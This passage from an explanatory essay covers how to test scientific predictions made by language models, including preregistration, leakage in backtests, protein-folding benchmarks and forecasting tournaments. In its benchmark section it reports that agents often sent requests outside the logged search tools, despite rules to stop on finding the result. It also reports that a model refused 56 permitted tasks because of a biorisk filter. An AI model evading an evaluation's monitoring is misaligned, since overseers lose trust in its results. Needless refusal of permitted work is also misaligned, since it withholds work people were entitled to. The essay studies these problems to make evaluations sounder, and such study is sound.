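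Vaccaro combined nine models, three background instructions, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 defensible versions of one experiment. The index ranged from clearly negative (estimates moved away from the anchor) to above 1. By choosing which versions to report, a researcher could conclude that language models are anchored like people, that they are immune, or that they react in reverse. The researcher could even present the same effect in three models as a robustness check. Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and takes no position on whether the models really show anchoring. The extremes are also little guide to how common each result was.

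John Horton and colleagues had argued that preregistration makes little sense for experiments with AI agents. When one costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." All 2,430 versions would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours if run one after another. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion. Experiments on people are slow and expensive, which limits how many versions anyone can try before writing a plan. AI agents remove that limit, so a researcher can try versions until one works, register it that evening and run it again the next day.

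Repeating an experiment also offers less protection with language models than with people. If a psychologist's result was luck, a new sample will probably expose it. But a prompt that makes one model behave strangely may do so every time. The registered run and any exact repeat will then succeed, even though the general claim about language models is wrong. The low price Horton describes does help critics try other versions of the experiment, but Vaccaro doubts that many will, since reviewers are busy and the costs add up.

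Her template therefore covers the search as well as the final experiment. Authors must state how many prompts they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. They must also give the full text of every prompt, the exact version and settings of each model, any limits on its output, and how they will handle refusals and unreadable answers. If another model will grade the answers, they specify that model and its instructions too. Anyone who plans to test several models or wordings must list them all beforehand and report every result. Authors can also register a whole set of versions, like Vaccaro's 2,430, along with a rule for combining the results, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice.

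The authors also declare that they have not begun collecting data. Vaccaro admits that researchers can lie on the form, but she thinks a public record makes lying riskier. She encourages authors who use a company's model to archive everything they send and receive. Authors could still leave their failed attempts out of the archive, and often only the company that runs the model has another record of them.

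## Can data that already exist stand in for data still to come?

CASP predictors wait months for their results, and ForecastBench can't finish scoring its ten-year forecasts until the 2030s. People who want an answer sooner often test a predictor on results that already exist and try to keep those results away from it. This can work if Zahar and Worrall are right about use-novelty, the idea that a result counts in full as long as the predictor did not use it, but the main difficulty is showing that the predictor did not use it.

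Testers hide existing data in three main ways. In *blind analysis*, physicists work on their own data with the answer hidden until they have fixed their method. A laboratory can hold back finished results, as CASP's suppliers do. In a *backtest*, a system predicts results that appeared after a certain date, using only information from before it. For a language model, that date is usually its *training cutoff*, after which its developer says it added no more text to the training data.

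### Blind analysis in physics

Richard Feynman described how physicists corrected Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge. Millikan's figure was slightly too low because he had used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later measurements crept up towards the right value instead of jumping to it. Researchers who got a figure far above Millikan's looked for a mistake and usually found some reason to discard it, but they looked less hard when their figure was close to his.

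Blind analysis prevents this by hiding whether a correction would move the result toward the expected answer. The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured how fast the magnetic axes of muons (heavier relatives of the electron) wobble in a magnetic field. A mismatch with theory could have pointed to unknown particles. Two scientists outside the team set the experiment's clock slightly off its stated rate and kept the true setting secret. If the clock ran slow by ten parts in a million, for example, every frequency would come out ten parts in a million too high. Analysts who didn't know the size of the shift couldn't tell which way of cleaning the data brought the result closer to theory. Separate groups could still compare their analyses. The team finished the analysis and voted to reveal the clock setting before learning it in February 2021.

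Physicists searching for a rare type of event often hide all the data in the energy range where the event would show up. They choose their selection rules using simulations and the neighbouring data, and only then look at the hidden part. Gravitational-wave researchers have also tested themselves with artificial signals. In September 2010, a few of them secretly added one to the detectors' data. The rest of the collaboration analysed it and drafted a paper before learning, six months later, that it wasn't real.

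Blind analysis serves much the same purpose as preregistration, but it lets researchers adapt to surprises. Suppose a psychologist with a registered plan has to decide what to do about four participants who misunderstood the task. If somebody had scrambled the participants' group labels, the psychologist could exclude the four without knowing whether this helped the hypothesis.

Masking the data guards only against bias in the analysis. Everyone on the muon team knew what theory predicted and what an earlier experiment had found, and theorists were free to adjust their calculations to that earlier result. Masking also works only if the analysts can't look up what is hidden. Testers can't hide a fact that a language model has already learned, so they have to find facts it hasn't learned or disguise the question.

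### How the answer reaches a language model

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined published backtests and found *leakage*, meaning any route by which the answer reaches the predictor before it makes its prediction.

Training text is the most obvious route by which later information can reach a model. Developers state a cutoff to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, but they don't guarantee that it knows nothing later. Some cutoffs cover only the main body of text and not the user feedback that the developer collected afterwards. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues asked the model when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of 15 November,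 which did not become public until 8 November. They acknowledge that this isn't proof, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit and the model may have guessed.

Training text can also contain other people's forecasts. Since May 2023, users of the website Manifold have been betting on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and they have been explaining their bets. A model trained on that discussion can match the human forecasters by repeating their forecasts.

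A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, since most developers don't change a model after releasing it. But the tester then has to wait for events after the release, which the backtest was meant to avoid.

Web search can also reveal later information. Testers can limit results to pages from before a certain date, but websites update old pages without changing the date, or show current headlines beside them. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to pages dated January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

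Even correctly dated pages can reveal later events, because a present-day search engine selects which pages appear. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A model that saw these results could guess that something involving Wuhan and viruses was going to happen. A simple keyword search over a fixed archive of old pages would avoid this problem, but it would find less of what a forecaster needs.

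Documents written or revised after the forecast date can also distort a test. The energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many financial databases no longer show the original figures. A backtest on those databases therefore uses numbers that no investor had at the time. Testers can discard any document that mentions the outcome, but this can also make the test too easy. An earlier version of a discarded page may have contained evidence for the wrong answer, which a real forecaster would have had to weigh.

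The choice of questions is the least obvious way for answers to leak into a backtest. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A backtest in 2025 could include this question only because she had died in 2022, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and a "yes" could not yet have been confirmed. A model could therefore get the answer right from her birth date and the year of the test, without any information about her health.

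The question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" appeared in a set restricted to questions that had resolved by January 2024. Its answer had to be "yes", because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in that set, and at least 10% in another, could be deduced this way.

Even a small percentage of leaked questions matters when the best forecasters have similar scores. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.20 on sound questions and gets every leaked question exactly right. If 10% of the questions leak, its score improves to 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18. That 0.02 improvement is larger than the 0.017 gap between the best AI system and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in January 2026.

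Some testers write their questions after the events, from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand unless they already had some relevant information. Paleka and colleagues judged that more than 90% of the questions in that set were too specific in this way. Even weak classifiers could exploit such shortcuts to get over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

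Their main remedy is to use a question only if the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test. They concede that they have no proof that leakage raised any published score. Their argument requires only that it could have, because readers can't tell from the score alone whether it did.

### Recall or reasoning in protein folding

A dispute about proteins in late 2026 shows how hard it is to tell which explanation of a good score is right. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests had found evidence of binding to five targets. Some people predicted the end of specialised programs such as AlphaFold.

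Ouyang (2026), in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, mentions an independent benchmark on which general models also beat the best automatic methods of the early CASP rounds under the same conditions. The conditions can't really be the same, though, because the structures were secret when the original entrants predicted them and have now been public for decades.

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own programs, on targets from CASP's 2024 round. The agents had fixed time budgets and could not use other neural networks, so they couldn't run AlphaFold. They worked both with and without access to databases of protein sequences and structures. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had an average GDT_TS of 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them.

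Without databases, even the best agent did about as well on average as a random model, which scores between 20 and 30. With databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on targets with a close template, but got less than half its score when a search found no template. One would expect this pattern from a predictor that finds a related structure and adapts it, as CASP's entrants did for many years.

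The comparison shows how much the agents depend on the databases. Laboratories have been free to publish the 2024 structures since that round ended, so the agents may have memorised some of them, which the comparison can't show directly. But an agent that had memorised the answers in a usable form wouldn't have needed the databases. The low score is therefore evidence that the agents weren't simply recalling the answers, and also that they can't work out a fold from the sequence alone.

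Xinming Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave 22 language models the beginning of a protein and asked them for the next amino acid, then did the same with a shuffled copy. Shuffling keeps the amino acids but changes their order, so a model that predicts only from how common each amino acid is should do equally well on both. The 668 proteins came from 167 little-studied families, none with a solved structure or more than three papers, so the models could hardly have learned about them from articles.

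Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.9% and 7.5%. For the models from OpenAI and Google, and the openly available ones, the two scores differed by less than three percentage points. The recent Claude models also did better on larger protein families, as a program trained directly on sequences would. Xinming Tu concluded that Anthropic had trained them on large numbers of protein sequences.

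He and Leo Tianlai Chen then tried 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' stated cutoffs. None had an earlier relative that shared at least half of its sequence. The latest Claude models could still predict their sequences. Unless the cutoffs are wrong in the way Paleka and colleagues describe, the models can't have memorized those sequences and must have learned patterns that carry over to new proteins. But more distant relatives could still have been in the training text, and predicting the next amino acid is a different task from predicting a protein's shape.

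Fable 5.2 ranked first in both studies. It predicted sequences better than any of the open protein models that Xinming Tu tried, but without databases it could not use that knowledge to produce good structures. A single test of its "knowledge of proteins" would not have shown this difference.

To see how a model reached its answers, Ouyang asked Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model, to fold proteins as a human expert would, and monitored its reasoning for signs of memorisation. He concluded, as his title states, that such models rely on recall. If a model writes that it recognises a protein and then describes that protein's known structure, its success is weak evidence that it can reason from a sequence. A model that doesn't mention a known protein may still have remembered one, because its written reasoning need not include everything that affects its answer.

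"Recall" here can also mean reproducing the target's own structure, adapting a relative's structure, or applying patterns learned from thousands of protein families. Only reproducing the target's own structure would make a blind score meaningless, and testers could rule that out by giving the agents the targets of a live CASP round before the structures are public. AlphaFold relies a good deal on learned patterns, and some of its successes on proteins that switch between two shapes seem to come from memorised training structures.

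### Laboratory results that nobody has published

The largest attempt to combine hidden old results with unpublished ones is *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026). It gave AI agents descriptions of laboratory experiments and asked them to rank the experiments by outcome. In one task, an agent had to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product each had yielded. The versions differed in a single additive. The agents had up to eight hours, a computer and access to the web.

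The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for the measured order, 0 on average for a random order and −1 for the reverse. If *d* is the difference between an experiment's predicted rank and its measured rank, and there are *n* experiments without ties, then:

score = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

An agent that ranks five reactions correctly, except that it swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, scores 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

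The benchmark has 100 public tasks, which experts built from 85 papers published between January 2025 and August 2026, and 16 private tasks based on unpublished experiments. Since an agent might find or remember the published results, Tu and colleagues used four safeguards:

1. They keep the measurements in a separate grading system and remove identifying details from the task descriptions.
2. They forbid agents to use the source study, provide search tools that log every request, and require agents to stop if they come across the result.
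3. A program scans everything the tools return for signs of the source study.
4. The private tasks rest on results that aren't online at all.

The second safeguard relies on the agents' cooperation, because the search tools record requests without blocking them. In almost a quarter of the runs, the agent sent at least one request outside those tools, most often to download software. The scan flagged 110 of the 1,300 public runs. In 42 runs, the agent identified the source study even though the names had been removed from the task. In 42% of the scored runs, the agent reported remembering some relevant result.

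The flagged runs scored 0.053 higher than the same agents' other runs after adjusting for task difficulty, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.094). The scan can't detect that an answer was memorized if the model's output doesn't mention it, so the unpublished tasks provide a better check.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on the public tasks, 0.478. It refused 56 of the 100 tasks because of a filter for biological risks, so its score is based on the other 44 and adjusted for their difficulty. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.431. The median across all scored runs was 0.40, which corresponds to ordering about 64% of pairs of experiments correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

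If leaked answers had inflated the public scores, we would expect scores to fall on the unpublished tasks. These are the results for the nine set-ups with scores on at least 12 of the 16:

| Model | Public tasks | Unpublished tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 0.431 | 0.297 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.424 | 0.405 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 0.409 | 0.322 |
| Doubao | 0.315 | 0.320 |
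| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0.296 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.254 | 0.324 |
| HY4 | 0.245 | 0.360 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.239 | 0.206 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0.227 | 0.392 |

The average is 0.32 in both columns, so there is no sign of a general fall. But the top three models dropped from an average of 0.42 to 0.34, while the other six rose from 0.26 to 0.31. The strongest models may have owed part of their lead to remembering more of the literature. The change could equally be noise, because no two models differed detectably on the unpublished tasks. Scores also varied widely between those tasks. Every model scored at least 0.89 when ranking battery electrolytes by how well they conduct, but none scored above 0.07 when ranking battery electrolytes by the voltage range they tolerate.

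The two sets aren't matched, either. Tu and colleagues chose most of the public tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in trial runs, but they didn't choose the private tasks this way. If the public tasks were harder on average, leakage could have raised the public scores to the level of the private ones. The safest conclusion is that the models have some real ability to predict experiments, since 12 of the 13 set-ups beat random guessing on results they could not have seen.

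The models' rankings correlated more strongly with one another (0.52 on average) than with the measurements (0.33). One reason is that the models tend to predict steady trends. When experiments differed in something like temperature or concentration, a quarter of the submitted rankings followed it almost perfectly, compared with 11% of the measured ones. The experts had avoided data with a simple trend, so predicting one is probably wrong less often in ordinary laboratory work. Even so, the finding counts against reciprocal scoring, which would have rewarded models for making the same mistake as one another.

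### How much of the guarantee survives

Unpublished results are nearly as good as future data for ensuring that the predictor hasn't seen the answers. Outsiders have to trust that the laboratory kept the results secret, but they don't have to trust the predictor. However, the tasks aren't chosen independently of the results, because Tu and colleagues' experts had already seen the measurements when they wrote them. The tasks may also stop being blind tests for later models once the laboratory publishes, because its results can then enter those models' training text.

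As long as nobody can work out the masked value, blind analysis keeps the result from influencing the analysts' choices about as well as waiting for new data would. It does not show that the theorist did not know about earlier data. It can therefore make a measurement more trustworthy, but it does not make the result a prediction if the theory was built to fit it.

A backtest is the weakest substitute for predicting future data. The prediction comes after the result, so its value as a test depends on whether the model's training text included information about that result, and usually only the developer can inspect the text.

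Backtests are more dependable when a predictor does badly, because leakage usually raises scores. Without databases, the agents in Dream-Folding-Bench did no better than random models even though their training text might have contained the answers, which makes their failure convincing. A high score needs a second test on results that appeared after the model's release, which may mean waiting a few months.

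## Does a run of correct predictions support the theory or only the predictor?

Suppose a language model correctly ranks unpublished experiments it could not have seen, and also writes an explanation of the results. The ranking is good evidence that the model can predict such experiments. It is evidence for the explanation only if the ranking and the explanation are connected, and a blind test of the ranking doesn't check that.

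After Maher's coin caller makes 20 correct calls, an onlooker has reason to trust the next one but still can't say how the caller does it. This hardly matters in Maher's example, because the "theory" is only a list of flips, and anyone who can reliably call flips can reliably produce a true list. Most scientific theories also make claims about causes. If the caller says that the moon controls the coin, the correct calls support that claim only if someone could have derived them from it.

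The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts of how successful predictions could support the theory itself. Roger White, like Maher, treats success as a sign of a reliable method, and compares a theorist to an archer, whose hits are evidence of good aim. Barnes argues that an expert who endorses a theory before the evidence arrives must have reasons for it. Successful predictions support those reasons, which in turn support the theory. Both accounts seem to work only if the correct predictions follow from the theory, or at least from the expert's reasons for believing it.

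### When the predictor would have been right anyway

A harbour master could predict high tides accurately by extending the pattern in fifty years of records, while publishing a theory that the tides are the breathing of an enormous sea animal. Each forecast would be dated and made before the tide, but it would come entirely from the records and would be just as accurate if the harbour master blamed the wind instead. The harbour master might sincerely believe the theory, but an author could also do this deliberately to get a false theory accepted.

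How far a run of successes supports a theory depends on how often its author would have been right if the theory were false. For *n* independent predictions that all succeed, the odds in favour of the theory are multiplied by:

(P(correct | theory true) / P(correct | theory false))ⁿ

The table assumes that a theorist with a true theory predicts correctly 99% of the time. It gives the results for theorists with false theories and different levels of skill.

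| How often the author of a false theory would be right | Support for the true theory from 10 successes | Successes needed for support of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 150,000 to 1 | 4 |
| 50% | about 930 to 1 | 7 |
| 80% | 8.4 to 1 | 22 |
| 95% | 1.5 to 1 | 112 |
| 99% | 1 to 1 | no number is enough |

A reader who initially gave the theory a 10% chance should be almost certain of it after ten successes in the first row. In the 95% row, the same ten successes raise the probability from 10% to only about 14%. A wrong prediction in that row is five times as likely if the theory is false (5% against 1%), so one failure cancels about 39 successes.

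The harbour master's case belongs near the bottom of the table. In Mayo's terms, the blind test is a severe test of the forecaster, because a guesser would fail it, but a very mild test of the theory about the sea animal. The better a forecaster can predict without the theory, the less each further success supports the theory.

### AlphaFold and how proteins fold

DeepMind entered CASP with a program and no written theory of folding, so its results, though very convincing, could only show that AlphaFold was a good predictor. In August 2020, one assessor, Nick Grishin, remarked that the group behind the best models was either close to solving the folding problem or cheating somehow. Lupas and colleagues, who were assessing the same round, had X-ray data for a receptor protein but had failed for almost ten years to work out its structure. They solved it readily by starting from AlphaFold 2's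 models, which could not have been copied from a known structure because none existed.

How the chain reaches that structure is a separate question. A protein has far too many possible shapes to try them all, yet it folds fast enough for a living cell. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues, 2026) describes two main explanations. In *energy landscape theory*, the chain drifts over a rugged, funnel-shaped energy landscape towards its most stable shape. In *foldon models*, pieces of the protein lock into place in a partly fixed order. Neither has given biologists a general way to predict the folding path from the sequence. Because both allow the protein to reach its measured structure, AlphaFold's accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

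The program might still have learned something about folding that nobody has written down. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) compared laboratory data on 170 proteins with the intermediate shapes that AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs produce on the way to a final answer. One task was to tell proteins that fold in a single step from those that pass through an intermediate stage. AlphaFold 2 was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 66% for a formula that used only the length of the chain. Skill at predicting structures did not seem to help either. Of the five programs that Outeiral and colleagues ran 200 times on each protein, the worst at predicting structures was the second best at this task.

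They had only one run of AlphaFold 2 for each protein. More importantly, the steps a program takes need not resemble the movements of a real protein, so a program could fail this test and still have learned some physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, present evidence that AlphaFold did learn some. They think it learned an approximate *energy function*, a way of scoring how stable a shape is, and uses data on related proteins to find the right region to search. They used the learned function to rank candidate structures by quality.

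*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* takes a position between these two, concluding that AlphaFold learned an energy function that probably resembles nature's only near the most stable shapes. This would explain both earlier results, because the final structure depends on where the energy is lowest, while the folding path depends on how the energy changes among less stable shapes, which AlphaFold may have wrong. Memorized structures can also mislead AlphaFold. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* reports that the program can get a protein wrong when its training data contained a relative with a different fold.

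Scientists and philosophers disagree about how much the missing explanation matters. Lupas and colleagues dismiss as semantics the objection that a solution should bring understanding, although they count the folding path among the problems still to be solved. The philosopher Daria Zakharova argues that the principles hidden in AlphaFold are scientific knowledge even if no human can grasp them, as long as they play a proper part in the collective work of science. Eric Winsberg argues in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor* that scientific progress no longer requires simple theories. By contrast, *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) describes AlphaFold as an oracle that has not directly given us new understanding, which would require ideas people can apply in new situations without running the full computation.

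Zakharova's position seems reasonable for a biologist who needs a structure. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know how a mutation makes a protein misfold, which Griffié and colleagues list among the things an accurate structure doesn't reveal. It also can't help anyone choose between two written explanations of folding, because nobody can tell from the program which one it supports.

### Theories by people and by language models

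Unlike AlphaFold, a language model can provide a written theory along with its predictions. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) collected theories and predictions about academic writing on inequality from 25 language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students. The team used machine learning on a large sample of papers to find which of 13 features best predicted whether a paper discussed racial or gender inequality. The features included the journal's field and the estimated share of female authors.

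Before seeing these results, contributors picked the five features and three pairs of features that they expected to matter most for each kind of inequality, and said whether each would make such a paper more or less likely. For single features, the score is the number of correct picks with the right direction minus the number with the wrong direction, all divided by five. A person who picks three of the right features but gets one direction wrong scores (2 − 1)/5, or 0.2. Random picks score 0 on average.

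| Task | Average person | Average language model |
|---|---|---|
| Racial inequality, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 |
| Gender inequality, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 |
| Racial inequality, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 |
| Gender inequality, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.013 |

The models were significantly better on the second and third tasks, and the other two were effectively ties.

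Two professors and GPT-5.5 then rated the written theories without knowing who had produced them. GPT-5.5 rated all 784, and the professors rated samples of 160 and 80. All three preferred the models' theories. GPT-5.5's ratings agreed closely with the professors' (a correlation of 0.82), which suggests it wasn't just favoring the prose of other language models. The raters scored clarity, causal reasoning, depth, creativity and persuasiveness, and a false theory can score well on all five.

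The models' theories were also more complicated than the people's. Before seeing the results, a typical model drew about seven causal paths and five hidden variables, while a typical person drew about five paths and two hidden variables. The model also wrote more than twice as many words. GPT-5.5 gave higher marks to theories with more causal paths. But people with more complicated theories did not predict noticeably better than other people, nor did models with more complicated theories predict noticeably better than other models, and Li and colleagues call the complexity partly ornamental.

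They also argue that the models' theories were more than impressive nonsense, since the models predicted better on two of the four tasks. This doesn't quite follow, because contributors chose their predictions before writing their explanations. A model could have picked the right features some other way and then written a plausible story about them, as the harbour master did.

The way contributors revised their explanations after seeing the results gives some reason to suspect this. People rewrote their explanations more when their predictions had done badly, as one would expect if the two were connected. The models rewrote theirs more heavily overall, but by about the same amount whether their predictions had been good or bad. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may just have written a fresh answer to a longer prompt. If so, a failed prediction had little bearing on which theory a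 model offered next.

### Having somebody else derive the predictions

One remedy is to have a reader, instead of the author, make the predictions that test a theory. The reader gets the written theory but not the author's forecasts, and uses it to predict new cases that somebody else has chosen. The reader has to be less capable than the author, because someone who could forecast the results unaided might succeed without using the theory. For comparison, a second reader of similar ability predicts the same cases without the theory.

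Suppose the reader without the theory is right 40% of the time, the reader with it 80%, and the author 95%. If the readers are otherwise alike, the jump from 40% to 80% must come from the document. Ten correct predictions in a row from the reader who has the theory would favour a useful document over a useless one by (0.80/0.40)¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. The gap between 80% and 95% could come from the reader's mistakes or from something the author knows but left out of the theory.

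Syrjänen offers a philosophical reason for a test like this. He argues that support for a theory should depend on whether the results follow from the theory itself, not on who predicted them or when. Li and colleagues' materials would allow a simple version of the test, in which a reader works out which five features each written explanation implies, without seeing its author's list of predictions.

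The main drawback of having readers derive the predictions is that a true theory will fail if the reader isn't skilled enough. Syrjänen recounts that after astronomers measured the bending of starlight in 1919, the president of the Royal Society said nobody could put Einstein's theory into words that an ordinary person would understand. He added that people could easily understand that Einstein had predicted the bending and been right. If ordinary readers had been required to derive that prediction, general relativity would have failed the test. Organisers can train readers or give them software, but this takes time, and the more help readers get, the harder it is to tell whether the theory or the help produced the answer.

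A theory can also pass for the wrong reason. If the harbour master added an appendix to the book with the fifty years of records and a rule for extending them, readers could predict the tides very well from the appendix alone. To catch this, the organisers can remove parts of the theory and see whether the readers' predictions get worse. If the readers do just as well without the chapters on the sea animal, their success doesn't support the book's claims about the animal.

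Some philosophers apply similar reasoning to the history of science. The caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, was wrong but made successful predictions. Some argue that the parts responsible for those predictions survived in later theories. Leconte more cautiously argues that success shows that some part of a theory is true, but not which part. Separating the theory's claims can sometimes identify that part, but if the claims are tightly connected, removing one may make it impossible to calculate any predictions.

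### Rivals that predict the same results

A theory can be false even if every part of it is needed to make its predictions. Ptolemaic astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe, successfully predicted some new facts. Readers who derived those predictions from the theory alone would have shown only that it was useful.

The difficulty is worst when two theories imply the same results. Astronomers can calculate the time of the next solar eclipse from Newton's theory of gravity or from Einstein's, and the two answers differ by too little for anyone watching to notice. If a result has a 99% chance under both theories, observing it multiplies the odds between them by 0.99/0.99, or 1, so even a thousand correctly predicted eclipses would leave the odds unchanged.

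If two theories predict the same eclipse, we can't use the dates of the predictions to choose between them, even if one theory's supporters published a century before the other's. An early date shows only that the supporters didn't adjust their theory to fit the eclipse, and that could be true of both theories.

Several philosophers have therefore defined a novel prediction partly by what rival theories predict. For Alan Musgrave, a result counts as novel if the best competing theory doesn't imply it. Mercury's orbit then counts as a novel prediction of Einstein's theory, because Newton's theory did not straightforwardly give the right figure. An ordinary eclipse doesn't count, since Newton's theory predicts it too. Jarrett Leplin similarly requires that no other theory available at the time gives a good reason to expect the result. Critics object that this favours whichever theory came first,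 because a rival proposed later could explain the result equally well and would threaten the first theory just as much.

### Testing where the rivals disagree

If the rival theories predict different results, testing those predictions can quickly distinguish between them. Suppose each theory gives its own predicted result a 90% chance and its rival's a 10% chance. One result then favours the theory that predicted it by 9 to 1, and three in a row favour that theory by 729 to 1. By comparison, the able author in the earlier table needed 112 successes to reach 100 to 1. An independent reader should still derive the predictions, because an author who can forecast the result by other means may reinterpret a vague theory to match that forecast.

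Such tests can be expensive and hard to interpret. Einstein's theory implied that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice the figure from Newton's theory. British astronomers travelled to Brazil and to an island off West Africa to measure this small angle during the 1919 eclipse. Two sets of results supported Einstein, but a third, from Brazil, seemed to count against him. The astronomers discarded it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo considers this a legitimate use of evidence, while Robert Hudson argues that the evidence against the mirror was weaker than it looks. The conclusion depended partly on a judgment the astronomers made after seeing the photographs.

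Supporters of the losing theory can also change it to fit the result. Chemists once believed that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. When they found that certain substances gain weight as they burn, some chemists proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Organisers can ask both sides to state beforehand which results would count against their theories, but neither side can foresee every excuse it may later find convincing.

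Griffié and colleagues note that the energy-landscape and foldon accounts of protein folding are not mutually exclusive. To test one against the other, somebody would first have to state them precisely enough to conflict, perhaps over whether copies of a given protein assemble their pieces in the same order. Experimenters can now follow single molecules as they fold, but they have no shared archive of folding paths comparable to the Protein Data Bank, so each test would need a good deal of new laboratory work.

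These tests compare only theories that people have thought of. If two theories make the same predictions about everything that anyone can measure, judges have to choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity or how convincing each theory sounds.

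## How can predictors raise their scores without having better theories?

A contest between rival theories is useful only if the scores depend on the theories. Even without seeing the answer early, predictors can also score well through luck, easy questions, exaggeration or interference with the result.

### Many entries, one winner

Suppose a swindler writes out all 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 coin flips and emails each one to a different person before the first toss. One recipient is bound to get a perfect list with a genuine date on it, whether or not the swindler has a reliable method. Taken alone, that list looks as impressive as the 20 correct calls that gave Maher's caller about a 51% chance of having such a method, but a recipient who learns about the other emails should go back to the starting probability of one in a million.

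In large contests, less accurate forecasters can beat more accurate ones without cheating. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 300 forecasters answering 100 yes-or-no questions. The best knew the true probabilities almost exactly, and the worst were typically off by 30 percentage points. The most accurate forecasters never won, and the winner was most likely to be around 100th in accuracy.

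If every question is a fair coin toss, a perfect forecaster says 50% each time, and the squared errors over 100 questions add up to 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random should expect a total of 26, but luck typically moves that total by about 1 in either direction, so this forecaster has roughly a one in seven chance of beating the perfect one. With ten such forecasters, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is over 75%.

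Aldous assumed that forecasters make independent errors, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Better forecasters also won more often in his model when even the best were fairly inaccurate. Organisers can guard against lucky winners by testing them again on new questions, as the Good Judgment Project did with its superforecasters.

A company can also enter many times and show only its best result. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by having users vote between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

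The remedy is to count every submission. Organisers can require predictors to register all their predictions, or limit the number of entries, as CASP does with its limit of five models. They can also demand stronger evidence when there are more entrants, most simply by dividing the significance threshold by the number of entrants. With ForecastBench's 527 entrants, a 5% threshold falls to about 0.0095%.

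Dominus made a rougher check by setting aside the 437 entries that were clearly worse than the market before any correction. If the other 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two of them would look significantly better by chance, and two did. None of these corrections can account for unrecorded attempts.

### Safe and vague predictions

Forecasters can also get a good record by answering questions that almost anyone would get right, and a theorist could pass many such tests with a worthless theory. Dominus found that the market price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100% on about half of ForecastBench's market questions.

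To prevent this, organisers can ask supporters of rival theories for their own probabilities on the same questions. They need to do so before the outcome, because afterwards many people will say that they expected it. Here is how a safe prediction compares with a risky one:

| | Safe prediction | Risky prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Theory's probability | 95% | 70% |
| Rival's probability | 94% | 20% |
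| Change in the odds for the theory if it happens | × 1.01 | × 3.5 |
| Change in the odds for the theory if it doesn't | × 0.83 | × 0.38 |
| Expected Brier score if the theory's probability is right | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Twenty successful safe predictions multiply the odds that a theory is right by only about 1.24, much less than one successful risky prediction does. But the safe predictor gets a lower (better) Brier score, which looks far more impressive.

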